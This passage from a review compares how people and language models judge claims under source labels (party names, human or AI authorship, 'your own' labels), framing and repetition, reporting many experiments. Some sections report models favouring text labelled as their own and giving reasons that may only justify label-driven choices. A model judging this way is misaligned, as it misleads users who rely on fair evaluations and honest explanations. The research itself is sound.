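| Stiftung Wissenschaft und Politik, a foreign-policy think tank | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Politician from the Left Party | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Chaos Computer Club, an association of hackers | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Federal Office for Information Security | 0.78 | 0.82 |

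Both models rated the plea to focus on national security highest when it was attributed to the federal office and lowest when it was attributed to the hackers of the Chaos Computer Club. The gap was 0.43 for Claude but only 0.12 for GPT-4o. A lack of expertise cannot explain the Club's low ratings, since few groups know more about computer security, but the Club is an unlikely author for such a plea.

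Claude sometimes gave this kind of reason. It rated an argument for keeping Germany's constitutional limit on public debt at 0.65 with no source, and at 0.60 under the name of Saskia Esken, whom the prompt called co-chair of the Social Democrats. It said this was because the position seemed inconsistent with her party's usual support for public spending. An unexpected source could also raise a rating. An argument for *loosening* the same limit rose from 0.65 to 0.75 under the name of Christian Lindner, a former finance minister known for fiscal strictness. Claude reasoned that the economic case must be strong if it had changed Lindner's mind. If Claude had simply adopted Lindner's usual view, the rating would be expected to fall.

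These runs are a poor basis for estimating effects. In nearly all of them the model could see its earlier ratings of the same text, which may have led it to vary its answers or keep them the same. In eight runs it gave every source the same rating. Three runs with Claude on whether AI regulation mainly helps large companies suggest that seeing earlier answers affects the ratings. The ratings spanned 0.25 and 0.30 in the two ordinary runs, but only 0.03 in a run where the questioning model deleted each answer before the next request. That run also showed the text with and without a source in the same message, so the comparison is not clean. Loi has withdrawn several claims from earlier versions of the paper, including an estimate that the models penalised one political side three times as heavily as the other.

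Loi then designed a proper test and publicly registered the plan before collecting the data. He reports the test in *The Argument and the Letterhead* (2026) and summarises it in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*. He used six fixed texts, two with opposing positions on each of three topics: American AI policy, Germany's debt limit and Swiss nuclear energy. Each text appeared under paired sources, nearly always ones expected to hold opposing views, and the model rated each combination of text and source in a separate request. Loi collected 2,976 usable ratings from five chat models and from Jev, an automated evaluator with its own scoring scheme.

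The clearest result came from GPT-6 Sol, with the anti-war group CODEPINK and the student group College Republicans as sources:

| Argument | CODEPINK | College Republicans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on national security | 0.359 | 0.639 | −0.280 |
| Based on civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 | +0.021 |

The interaction is

(0.359 − 0.639) − (0.742 − 0.721) = −0.280 − 0.021 = −0.301.

Sol's rating therefore depended on which source was paired with which text, and not only on a general preference for one group. CODEPINK's lead on the civil-rights argument is too small to count as a real reversal. Still, the narrower gap is unlikely to be a ceiling effect, because 0.74 is well below the maximum.

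Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Sol all had interactions larger than 0.05 in at least one German and one Swiss comparison. GPT-4o and Jev had interactions below 0.05 for every pair, though source labels may still affect their ratings. Sol and Sonnet 5 are much newer than GPT-4o, so the effect has evidently not disappeared with newer models.

A rule that penalised sources for leaving their political side would not explain all the ratings. It should have treated the far-right AfD and the Young Liberals, a youth organisation close to Lindner's party, alike, because both oppose more public debt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still favoured one over the other, by amounts that varied with the text. Loi did not vary a source's fame, credibility or expertise separately from its expected position, so any of these could have contributed.

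The test also had no blind condition, so the gap on the national-security argument could be a penalty for CODEPINK, a bonus for the College Republicans or both.

Loi criticises the models for failing to separate whether the source really made the argument, how far to trust the source, and how good the argument is. Doubt about who wrote a text can be reasonable, but it doesn't justify a lower score for the argument's strength.

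### Austrian manifestos, read by people and by models

None of these experiments gave people the same texts and labels as the models. Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik and Thomas Meyer (2018) ran an experiment with people in Austria, and *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024) repeated it with language models, so the two sets of results can be compared.

Political scientists routinely have trained readers, called coders, classify sentences from party manifestos. In the original experiment, ten coders each read 200 statements on immigration and integration from Austrian manifestos of 1986 to 2013, and classified each statement's stance on immigration as positive, negative or neutral/unclear. The researchers had removed all signs of the true author, then added a randomly chosen party name to some statements and no name to others. For example, "We stand for a modern and objective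 immigration policy" could become "We Greens stand for a modern and objective immigration policy".

The coders had to decide what the statement meant, not whether they agreed with it or found it credible. Asch thought an author's name changes this meaning. The Green label made the coders read statements as more favourable to immigration, and the far-right Freedom Party label made them read them as less favourable. The names of the two centrist parties had no detectable effect.

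Vallejo Vera and Driggers gave the same statements and instructions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. They had each model classify every statement under all five conditions, in separate requests. They set output randomness to its minimum, repeated each request ten times and used the most common answer.

They analysed both sets of answers with ordered logistic regression. This method assumes that every statement has a hidden score, and that a coder answers "positive" when the score is above an upper threshold and "negative" when it is below a lower one. A party label moves the score up or down. These are the estimated shifts, compared with no label:

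| Party label | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Greens | 1.06 | 2.19 |
| Social Democrats (centre-left) | 0.00 | 1.03 |
| People's Party (centre-right) | −0.09 | −0.37 |
| Freedom Party (far right) | −0.80 | −2.77 |

The party labels' effects went in the direction one would expect for each party. The Green label had the largest effect on people, while the Freedom Party label had the largest effect on models. The Social Democrat label also affected the models, but not people.

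### Why one label is worth 14 points or 46

Vallejo Vera and Driggers also converted the shifts into percentage points. The Green label raised the chance that a person called a statement positive by 22 points. For the models, two analyses of the same answers gave increases of 13.9 and 45.6 points, so the models look either less affected than people or about twice as affected, depending on the analysis.

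The analyses differ in whether they take account of how positive each statement is in itself. In the method they used, the chance of a "positive" answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(t − c − s)),

where t is the upper threshold, c is the shift that the label causes and s is the statement's own leaning.

The 13.9-point difference comes from an analysis that leaves out s and pools all 200 statements. The estimates are t = 0.33 and, for the Green label, c = 0.56. Without a label, c is 0 and the chance is 1 / (1 + e^0.33), or 42%. With the Green label, it is 1 / (1 + e^−0.23), or 56%. The difference of about 14 points is an average over clear and unclear statements.

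The other analysis estimates s for each statement, and estimates t at 1.78 and c at 2.19. The figure of 45.6 is for a statement in the middle of the range (s = 0). Without a label, such a statement has a 14% chance of a "positive" answer and a 77% chance of a "neutral" one. With the Green label, the chance of "positive" rises to 60%.

An invented example shows how both figures can be right. Suppose that 70 of 100 statements are so clear that no label changes how a model reads them, and the other 30 are vague. If the Green label turns 46% of the vague statements positive, about 14 statements change. The effect is then 46 percentage points among the vague statements and about 14 across the whole set.

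The human figure of 22 also comes from an analysis that accounts for each statement's leaning, so Vallejo Vera and Driggers compare it with 45.6 and conclude that party labels affect models more than people. This is the right comparison, but it may still exaggerate the difference. Logistic regression measures a shift relative to unexplained variation, so the same influence produces a larger number when there is less of that variation. The models' answers, which were the most common of ten nearly identical runs, leave less of it than the answers of ten people, who disagree with one another and make careless mistakes.

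A fairer comparison would use the plain share of statements called positive with and without the label. For the models, the difference is close to the 14-point figure. For people, it would probably be below 22, because the statements they rated included clear ones too. It therefore remains uncertain whether the models react more than people to the Green label, and by how much. The Social Democratic label is better evidence of a difference, because consistency cannot turn an effect of zero into a large one, but the human estimate is too imprecise to rule out a small effect.

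The labels also changed how well a model could stand in for a human coder. Vallejo Vera and Driggers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. GPT-4o's agreement with the human coders was 0.68 when statements carried the Social Democrats' name and 0.37 when they carried the Freedom Party's.

Sources hardly affected GPT-4o's judgements in Loi's argument-strength tests, but party labels changed how it classified Austrian statements. Many of those statements are vague, so the coder has to decide what they mean. The party's name helps with this, since a "modern" immigration policy probably means something different to the Greens than to the Freedom Party. Loi's texts stated their positions outright, so a label had less to clarify.

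Vallejo Vera and Driggers think the models learned these associations from text in which party names appear near certain views on immigration. That would be a case of inheritance, and it is plausible. But their experiment did not examine or change any training text, and they acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of the answers this mechanism explains.

### Party cues without a party

The Austrian coders could have used the labels purely as information. Other experiments were designed to make people reason as partisans, and models reproduce those results much less well. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four of these experiments on ten models. Motivated reasoning means processing information to reach a conclusion one wants, such as agreement with one's party, rather than simply the most accurate one.

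The four original experiments had 8,558 participants and 73 conditions between them:

- Bolsen, Druckman and Cook (2014) asked about an American energy law. They varied which parties supported it, and told some participants that they would have to justify their party affiliation and others that they would have to justify their opinion. The prospect of justifying their affiliation moved people towards their party's position.
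- Bolsen and Druckman (2015) described fracking and carbon nanotubes. Support fell when they presented the science as politicised, and warnings or corrections restored it.
- Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013) gave strong and weak arguments about oil drilling and about legal status for young immigrants. People moved towards their party's side, both in their opinions and in their ratings of the arguments, but only when they read that the parties were polarised.
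- Mullinix (2016) used a tax cut and an education bill, and in some conditions swapped the positions that the parties would normally take.

Pate and colleagues gave the models the same material and collected at least 44 answers per condition. They then ranked the conditions by how much support people had expressed, or how far their support had changed, and compared this with the ranking from each model. Where the original results were split by party, they used the Democrats', because most models lean left. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings match, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Only three models answered often enough to give a result for all four experiments:

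| Model | Energy law | Fracking and nanotubes | Drilling and immigration | Tax and education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.53 | 0.50 | −0.26 | 0.19 |
| o3-mini | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.08 |

The highest value, 0.53, is only moderate, and no model consistently matched people well. Some mismatch would have appeared even if models reacted exactly like people, because both sets of averages vary by chance. Each condition had, on average, about 117 people and 49 answers from each model. But chance can hardly explain values near or below zero.

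People's opinions also followed their judgements of the arguments more closely than the models' did. In the drilling and immigration experiment, tau between support for a policy and the rated advantage of the arguments for it was 0.79 for people and between 0.38 and 0.77 for the models. In the tax and education experiment, it was 0.90 for people and at most 0.66 for any model. So a model could rate the arguments for a policy as stronger without supporting the policy more.

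Refusals removed much of the data. Pate and colleagues dropped a model from an analysis if more than a tenth of its answers were missing in any condition, which excluded Claude 4.5 Haiku from every analysis. Some models refused more often under particular conditions. Claude 3 Haiku, for instance, failed to answer the energy questions only when it was told it would have to justify its party affiliation. An average over the remaining answers can therefore reflect which prompts a model answered as well as how it rated the policy.

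The results show that party cues do not affect models in the way they affect people, but they do not show that models are unaffected. A model has no party, so an instruction to prepare to defend its party should have little effect. Earlier researchers reported something like motivated reasoning in models they had assigned a political identity. But when Pate and colleagues reran the experiment on fracking and nanotubes with models playing people of various demographic backgrounds, the answers still did not match the human results.

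## Labels that say a human or an AI wrote the text

Party names and nationalities appear throughout the text that language models learn from, usually alongside opinions about them. The label "written by AI" has a much shorter history. People had few occasions to react to machine-written prose before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. As early as 1991, though, Raymond Gibbs and colleagues reported that readers found the same metaphors more meaningful when told they came from a famous poet than when told they came from a computer program.

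Because AI writing has a short history, a model's preference about AI authorship has fewer possible origins than a preference for experts, which could come from almost anywhere in human writing. A model could have learned a preference about AI authorship from older stories and essays about machines, from recent arguments about AI writing, or from post-training, in which developers teach the model how to talk about people and about itself.

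Labelling a text as human or AI also helps distinguish between two things a model might have learned from people. People who prefer human writers are favouring their own kind. A model that copied this preference literally would also prefer human writers, but a model that learned to favour its own kind would prefer texts by AI, or by itself.

### How people react to the label

People mark down writing labelled as AI-written most consistently when it is creative. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* describes 16 experiments with 27,000 participants, run between March 2023 and June 2024, in which people rated creative work lower when they learned an AI had written it or helped to write it. The researchers think this is because people find such work inauthentic.

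The penalty was smaller for a news article. Cheong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Transparency?*, showed 1,970 people the same human-written article about health, some of them with a notice that AI tools had assisted with it. Those who saw the notice rated the article lower for trustworthiness, completeness and quality, and were less willing to share it. The penalty was less than 0.15 points on a seven-point scale. About a fifth of participants could not correctly recall whether there had been a notice, which probably made the measured effect smaller.

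In *The disclosure dilemma* (2025), 1,500 people read public health messages. Those told at the start that an AI had written the message found it less credible and remembered 17% less of it. Hovland and Weiss's students, by contrast, learned about as much from distrusted sources as from trusted ones, but their booklets named the source only at the end.

A text can get a lower rating and still be just as persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had people read messages about public policies that carried an AI label, a human label or no label. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of the participants who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how far views moved, how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share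 it.

Earlier findings were mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, cites an experiment in which people rated arguments as less persuasive when they were labelled as written by an AI rather than a human. That result is compatible with the finding from Gallegos and colleagues, because how persuasive people say an argument is and how much it changes their views are different measures.

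The evidence on moral judgements is harder to interpret. In Garcia, Qian and Palminteri's *A moral Turing test* (2026), 153 people read answers to moral dilemmas, with reasons, from other people and from two versions of GPT-3.5. They guessed whether a person or a model had written each answer, earning a small payment for each correct guess, and recorded whether they agreed with it. They guessed correctly 64% of the time with the older version and 71% with the newer one. They agreed more with answers they believed were human, whoever the real author was.

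However, Garcia and colleagues did not use labels to assign participants' beliefs about who wrote each answer, so judgements of the answers could have influenced those beliefs. Someone who finds an answer cold or wrong may conclude that a machine wrote it. One result suggests that this may have happened. In dilemmas such as whether to push a person off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley, participants agreed more with the AI's answers than with people's, but tended to believe that the acceptable answers came from people.

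### Flawed arguments under five labels

*Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) tested how the label affects judgements of reasoning. People and models were given the same short comments on news articles, some sound and some containing one of eight common fallacies. One comment argued that fear of snakes had long saved lives in Nepal, so people there should stick to the tradition.

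The researchers showed 505 Americans 32 comments each, half of them fallacious. Each participant saw either the same label on every comment or no labels. Participants rated how logically accurate each comment was from 1 to 5, which is close to rating argument strength. At the end, they rated how much they trusted the commenter.

| Label | Logic of fallacious comments | Trust in the commenter |
|---|---|---|
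| None | 2.40 | 2.83 |
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |

Sound comments scored about 3.8 under every label. Fallacious comments scored 0.95 points higher with the "human" label than with no label, while the "AI" label made little difference. These readers were therefore more lenient towards humans, not harsher towards AI. A ceiling effect cannot explain why the "human" label didn't also raise the scores of sound comments, because 3.8 is more than a point below the maximum.

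The two mixed labels had very different effects. Participants took "human with AI assistance" to mean a person's ideas polished by a machine, and "AI with human assistance" to mean the reverse.

Nahar and colleagues favour a dual-process explanation, in which people check the reasoning less carefully when a label reassures them. In support of this, participants with the two more favourable labels finished in 25 minutes on average, about three minutes sooner than the others. But the size of the effect is still puzzling, because most readers of a news site would presumably assume that a person had written the comments, and yet a label confirming this raised ratings by almost a quarter of the scale.

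The researchers then gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same comments, labels and rating scale. The models also rated fallacious comments lower than sound ones, but by a similar amount under every label. After setting the other factors aside, the interaction between label and fallacy accounted for 44% of the remaining variation in people's ratings, but less than 1% in the models' ratings, where it was not significant. The labels had a small overall effect on the models' ratings, about 2% on the same measure, but no two labels differed reliably after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

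The labels hardly affected the models, but the models were no better at judging logic than people who saw no label. Gemini rated sound comments 1.24 points above fallacious ones, GPT-5.2 0.70 points and Claude 0.66, compared with about 1.4 points for those people. Under the "human" label, the gap in people's ratings shrank to about half a point, smaller than that of any model.

Nahar and colleagues also kept the comments neutral by removing sensitive subjects by hand and then using two models to screen out headlines that seemed politically biased or emotionally charged. The experiment therefore does not show how an AI label would affect models' judgements on contested subjects such as Taiwan, where nationality labels had their largest effects.

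### One anecdote in thirty styles

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, found that people and language models both preferred texts labelled as human-written, but the models' preference was much stronger. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*.

Haverals and Martin took their material from *Exercises in Style* (1947), in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells a trivial incident on a bus in 99 ways. They picked 30 of these from the English translation, including a sonnet, a version in Cockney dialect and one as science fiction, and had GPT-4 rewrite Queneau's plainest version in the same 30 styles. Then 556 people and 13 models saw pairs of passages, one by Queneau and one by GPT-4, and chose the one that better matched the style. Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels and some saw swapped labels.

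In a second experiment, 14 models each wrote their own versions and then judged every model's versions, including their own, against Queneau's. The table shows how often the judges chose the AI's passage.

| Labels | People | 13 models | 14 models, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% | 54.5% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% | 39.9% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% | 65.7% |
| Swapped minus correct | 13.7 points | 34.3 points | 25.8 points |

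In the first experiment, all 13 models favoured the human label more strongly than people did on average.

The labels were "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4", so a preference for the first could reflect respect for a famous author, as with the Nobel laureate's manuscript. To check this, Haverals and Martin gave the models the plain labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", and in another test compared "written by a human" with "written by an award-winning AI". The models' preference for the human label was about as large as before. These follow-ups did not include people, so Queneau's fame may account for some of people's 13.7-point preference.

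The models preferred text labelled as human even when it plainly broke the rules of its style. One style forbids the letter "e", and GPT-4's attempt contained nine. Models chose that attempt in 11 of 38 runs when the labels were correct, and in 23 of 36 when it was labelled as human. People chose it less often under the human label, in 6 of 33 cases compared with 12 of 31 under the correct one. These numbers are small. Language models are also bad at counting letters, so a fault that people could easily see may not have been obvious to the models.

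The reasons the models gave for their choices also changed with the labels. With correct labels, they praised the Cockney spelling in Queneau's translated passage as a commitment to the accent. When the same passage carried the AI label, one model called it "nearly incomprehensible". In the second experiment, swapping the labels reversed the model's choice in 32.5% of 5,846 comparisons. These changes resemble Asch's idea that a name changes what readers take a text to be. But the models wrote their reasons after choosing, so the reasons may only justify a choice that the label had already determined.

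### Choosing between texts and rating one

The two experiments got different results partly because they measured preference differently. Nahar and colleagues had people and models rate one comment at a time, whereas Haverals and Martin had them choose between two passages. When two passages seem about equally good, a small effect of the label can decide the choice, though it would hardly change a rating.

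A forced choice can also exaggerate the difference between people and models. Suppose two passages are equally good, and a human label makes either one seem 0.2 points better than the other. If everything else that affects the choice varies with a standard deviation of one point, judges will choose a given passage 58% of the time when it has the human label and 42% of the time when the other passage has it, a difference of 16 percentage points. If the standard deviation is only 0.4 points, the figures are 69% and 31%, a difference of 38 percentage points, although the label's effect is the same size. As with the Austrian manifestos, people's answers may be noisier than the models'.

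The type of judgement also matters. The best evidence for this comes from *Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026), in which people and eight models rated answers to health questions from 1 to 5 on qualities such as credibility and clarity. These ratings were averaged into a trust score. All eight models scored the same answers higher when they were labelled as human-written than when they were labelled as AI-written, and most of the differences were significant. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had barely reacted to labels when judging fallacies. Differences between models therefore cannot fully explain why only some experiments find a label effect.

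The 40 people in this experiment also gave higher average scores under the human label (3.80) than under the AI label (3.67). However, the paper's technical appendix gives the human label as "Human Professionals", so some of the difference may reflect the expertise that label implies.

Sun and colleagues also tried a meaningless label, "[TAG]", on several open-weight models. Scores under this label were closer to scores under the human label than to scores under the AI label. This suggests that these models marked down text labelled as AI, unlike the readers of fallacious comments, who gave extra credit to text labelled as human.

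A model's expectations of humans and AI may also differ by task. In *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models*, Tian (2026) had seven models rate "a human" and "an AI system" in separate prompts, with no text to judge. The models rated the human as more creative, but there was no clear difference in reliability or trustworthiness. If other models have similar expectations, an author label should affect their judgements of literary style more than those of logic. This explanation fits the health answers less well. The difference in creativity was also no longer distinguishable from zero when the models rated several things together in an English prompt.

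Cheong and colleagues tested people and two small models on a single news article, and people and models reacted about equally to the AI notice. The models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, lowered their ratings by 0.11 and 0.13 points when the notice was present. Unlike people, the models also reacted to the author's race or gender. GPT-4o-mini favoured Black authors over Asian ones and Qwen favoured women over men, but both preferences largely disappeared when the notice was present.

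More recent models differ in whether they favour human authors. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon four documents he had written, and changed only the file name, for example from "Document_from_Sergey" to "Document_from_ChatGPT". The models scored the quality of the writing from 0 to 10. An AI's name in the file name lowered the score by 0.09 points in GPT and 0.20 in Gemini, but raised it by 0.12 in Claude, compared with a neutral name or Sergey's.

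Some individual documents showed larger effects than these averages, in opposite directions. Claude gave one document 0.75 points more when the file name contained "Claude" than when it contained a rival's name, and gave another 0.56 points less. Popov also found that uploading the file, instead of including its name and text in the prompt, changed the effect. Four documents are too few to tell which features of a text make a label raise or lower its score.

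When Germani and Spitale's models rated their agreement with political opinions, it hardly mattered whether the label named a person or an AI.

Haverals and Martin offer two explanations for the models' preference. The models may have learned it from text where mentions of AI writing are often critical, or post-training may have taught them to treat human judgement as the standard. Only in the first case would the models have inherited people's dislike of AI writing. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the strongest preference of the 13 models, although its training text ended in September 2021, before ChatGPT existed. This is evidence against recent complaints about chatbots being the main cause, but older writing about machines and post-training both remain possible.

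### A model's own work

Researchers can test whether models favour AI-written text by telling a model that it wrote the text. In Satla and Nagaraj's experiment, the "own" label raised reliability ratings by only 0.105 points on a seven-point scale, and the models in the matched test still corrected every wrong answer under both labels. The rise was almost the same, 0.107 points, when the researchers requested the lowest randomness setting.

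*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect in a more subjective task. The study used no model-written text, to rule out the possibility that a model recognises its own writing style. Each of ten models picked 20 story ingredients, such as events and characters, from a fixed list of 200, and the models then rated one another's selections for qualities such as originality and coherence.

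Without labels, seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher average ratings. But some models made better selections, which most of the others also rated highly, and two gave nearly everything the same scores. After Chae and colleagues allowed for the quality of the selections and left out those two, the rest showed no overall preference for their own selections.

They then paired selections that a judge had rated about equally and labelled each one either "your own selection" or "another language model". These are the average ratings, from 1 to 7:

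| Who really made the selection | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed ratings by about 0.4 points, and the real author made almost no difference. All ten models gave higher ratings under the "own" label. Overall, the "own" label raised scores compared with the blind ratings, and the other label lowered them.

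This is about four times the effect that Satla and Nagaraj found, perhaps because nobody can check whether a set of story ingredients is right. The wording may also explain why Popov found that models did not consistently prefer their own brand when judging his human-written documents. A file name containing "Claude" does not identify Claude as the author, and it also evokes the brand's reputation.

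People often prefer their own work, so models could have learned the general habit from human writing. They cannot have learned from older text that these particular selections were theirs. Post-training that gives a model a consistent identity could also have produced the preference. Neither experiment used a human as the alternative author, so a model that prefers its own work to another model's might still rank a human's above both.

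## Wording and repetition: the same claim put differently, to people and to models

A source label identifies who made a claim. The wording can also give clues about the speaker, even when no name is attached. When people or language models react to a wording for this reason, they may be responding sensibly.

### Lean beef and fat beef

Attribute framing means describing one quality of a thing in two equivalent ways. In the standard example, from Levin and Gaeth's 1988 paper *How Consumers are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information*, consumers rated several qualities of ground beef labelled either "75% lean" or "25% fat". They rated the beef labelled "lean" better, but the difference was smaller when they tasted the meat.

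Levin and Gaeth explain this with an averaging model, in which a judgement is a weighted average of everything a person knows about the product. Suppose the "lean" label alone would lead to a rating of 80 and the "fat" label alone to 60. If the taste suggests 70 and counts three times as much as the label, the ratings become 72.5 and 67.5, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 5.

Kühberger regards attribute framing as a robust effect, though he knows of no meta-analysis of its overall size. By contrast, meta-analyses have found very small differences in effect, most of them not statistically significant, between messages that present the benefit of doing something and equivalent messages that present the harm of not doing it.

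The usual explanation for the beef result is that "lean" brings pleasant things to mind and "fat" unpleasant ones. Both labels describe the same beef, so on this explanation a shopper who prefers one is reacting to the wording.

### What a choice of words gives away

In 2006 Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie proposed a different explanation, known as information leakage. Speakers tend to mention whatever is unusually high or has increased, so their choice between logically equivalent wordings can give listeners extra information. For example, people are more likely to call a glass "half empty" if it was full before, and listeners can infer this from the phrase. Similarly, "75% lean" suggests that ground beef is usually less lean than this, and "25% fat" suggests that it is usually less fatty.

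Suppose a shopper thinks it equally likely that some beef is leaner or fattier than usual. Suppose also that people describe beef by its lean share 80% of the time when it is leaner than usual, but only 40% of the time when it is fattier. After hearing "75% lean", the shopper should put the probability that the beef is leaner than usual at

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.67.

After hearing "25% fat", the probability is

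(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.25.

Both phrases state the same fact about the beef, but they give different evidence about how it compares with other beef. A shopper who doesn't know what is normal therefore has a reason to rate it differently depending on the phrase.

An inference from wording can still mislead. In an experiment, the researcher picks the wording at random, so it carries no information, although the participants cannot know this. Wording is also uninformative when it never varies, as when a butcher labels all meat "lean".

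The tasting result fits both explanations, because tasting the meat gives people better information than any wording could. An experimenter could separate the explanations by telling everyone how lean ground beef normally is. The wording would then convey little new information, so any remaining difference would more likely come from the words' associations.

### "Girls are just as good as boys"

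Wording can convey a belief that the speaker would deny holding. In 2018 Chestnut and Markman studied sentences such as "Girls are just as good as boys at math". Taken literally, the sentence means that the two groups are equal. But people usually compare a thing with a standard, so putting boys second implies that boys set the standard. Some participants read a report containing such sentences, and others read the same report with girls and boys swapped. The first group was more likely to think that boys are naturally better at mathematics. Yet participants rated the sentences as fairly egalitarian when asked about them directly.

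In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effect depends on readers inferring something the report doesn't state. They gave 597 Americans one of the two versions of the report and asked which group was "naturally more skilled at math". The participants then copied out the part of the report that had influenced them most. The table shows how many chose boys.

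| | "Girls as good as boys" | "Boys as good as girls" |
|---|---|---|
| Cited one of the equality sentences (71% of participants) | 51% | 29% |
| Cited something else | 77% | 35% |

In a separate test about two invented peoples, the Balurians and the Arigans, participants guessed which sentence a journalist would write if he privately thought one people better at running, or guessed a journalist's private belief from her sentence. People who had picked the second-named group in the mathematics task gave the expected answer 80% of the time on average, compared with 70% for the rest. So people who were better at picking up implied meanings were more likely to be swayed by the wording, which is evidence against the idea that the effect is mere carelessness. This evidence is correlational, though, because Holmes and colleagues measured the skill but did not vary it.

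They think that many of those who cited the equality sentences noticed the hint about boys and rejected it. A further experiment supports this, using sentences that compared children from Montana and Wyoming, about whom Americans have no strong stereotype. Montana was chosen by 65% of participants when it came second in the sentence and 43% when it came first. Those who cited the sentences were influenced about as much as those who didn't, because they had no stereotype to reject.

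Participants had to choose one group, so the figures don't show how many thought the groups equal. The experiment on girls and boys had no condition without a report, but an experiment on two Canadian provinces did. Among people who read no report, 73% thought children from Alberta were better at mathematics than children from Manitoba. The figure was 58% among those who read that Manitobans were as good as Albertans, and 45% among those who read that Albertans were as good as Manitobans. Even with the first wording, which favoured Alberta, a smaller share thought Alberta's children were better than with no report.

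### Why negative statistics seem truer

These experiments measured what people concluded from a sentence, while others have tested whether people believe the sentence itself. In *Sad, thus true*, Hilbig (2009) found in three experiments that people were more likely to judge a statement true when its wording was negative. In a later experiment of the same kind, the negative version of one item was that vaccination in the Dominican Republic does not reach 30% of the population, and the logically equivalent positive version was that it reaches 70%.

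Hilbig suggested that negative information attracts more attention, and that thinking about a message for longer can make it more persuasive. He later argued that people lean more towards answering "true" to negative statements without knowing more about them.

Koch and Peter tested the effect with political messages in 2017. Positive wording made the messages seem less true and the politician less trustworthy. One reason, they argue, is that people have learned from the media to associate negative statements with news and positive ones with persuasion, so they suspect that a politician who states a figure positively is trying to persuade them. This resembles information leakage, except that the wording reveals the speaker's purpose rather than what is normal. A language model could learn the same association from published text, but none of the model experiments described below tests for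 it.

The effect is less dependable than the early results suggested. Hilbig's first experiments found differences of 0.60 to 0.82 standard deviations in favour of the negative wording, which psychologists would call medium to large. Jaffé and Greifeneder expected the same result but found the opposite in *Less Than I Expected and oh so True?*, which tested eight new statements about women in German-speaking countries. One was "30% of German-speaking women text while driving a car", and its positive version was that 70% do not. The 182 students judged 56% of the positive statements true and 50% of the negative ones, a difference of 0.33 standard deviations.

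To find out why, Jaffé and Greifeneder asked other students to guess the percentages. The statements that did seem truer in the negative version were those in which the bad thing was rarer than the students had guessed. When the researchers lowered the percentages in the negative statements below what people expected, the usual effect appeared. In their last experiment, they varied the percentages in both versions. Negative statements seemed truer when the figure was below expectations than when it was above them, while expectations made no consistent difference to positive statements. A low divorce rate is a negative statistic in Hilbig's sense, but it is good news to anyone who had feared a higher one, and people may find such news easy to accept.

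Five further studies in *Negative or Negated, Thus True?* separated sentences about bad things from sentences containing a negation such as "not". Negation was the more stable cause. In the texting example, the positive version contains the "not", so a preference for negated sentences would work against the usual effect. This may partly explain the reversal, though one item is not enough to be sure.

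Lindgren, Lindholm and colleagues (2022) found the effect again in *Trusting the Facts*, a survey experiment on statistics. But it depends on the statement, so a researcher testing for it in a model needs people's judgements of the same statements.

### Repetition

People rate claims as truer when they have met them before, even though repetition adds no evidence. Psychologists have known about this effect, called the illusory truth effect, since 1977. In a typical experiment, participants first rate how interesting they find little-known claims, such as "orchids grew wild in every continent". Minutes or weeks later, they rate how true those claims are, along with some new ones.

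The effect gets stronger with more repetitions and weaker with a longer delay. The effect vanishes if participants rate the claims for truth the first time they see them. The usual explanation is that familiar sentences are easier to process, and people take this ease, called fluency, as a sign of truth. That can be a reasonable rule of thumb when a claim keeps coming up in independent places, but it fails when all the repetitions come from one questionnaire or one election campaign.

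In *Wiederholung und Wahrheit*, Koch and Zerback showed people election slogans and varied how often one of them appeared. Repetition made that slogan more credible, but only to people who already knew something about its topic. This is a little surprising, since one might expect knowledge to protect people from a cue unrelated to the content.

### GPT-3 and the illusory truth effect

Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, ran the illusory truth experiment on 1,000 people and 1,000 participants simulated by a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. The design is unusually good because people and the model rated the same statements in the same order. But newer models have long since replaced GPT-3, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

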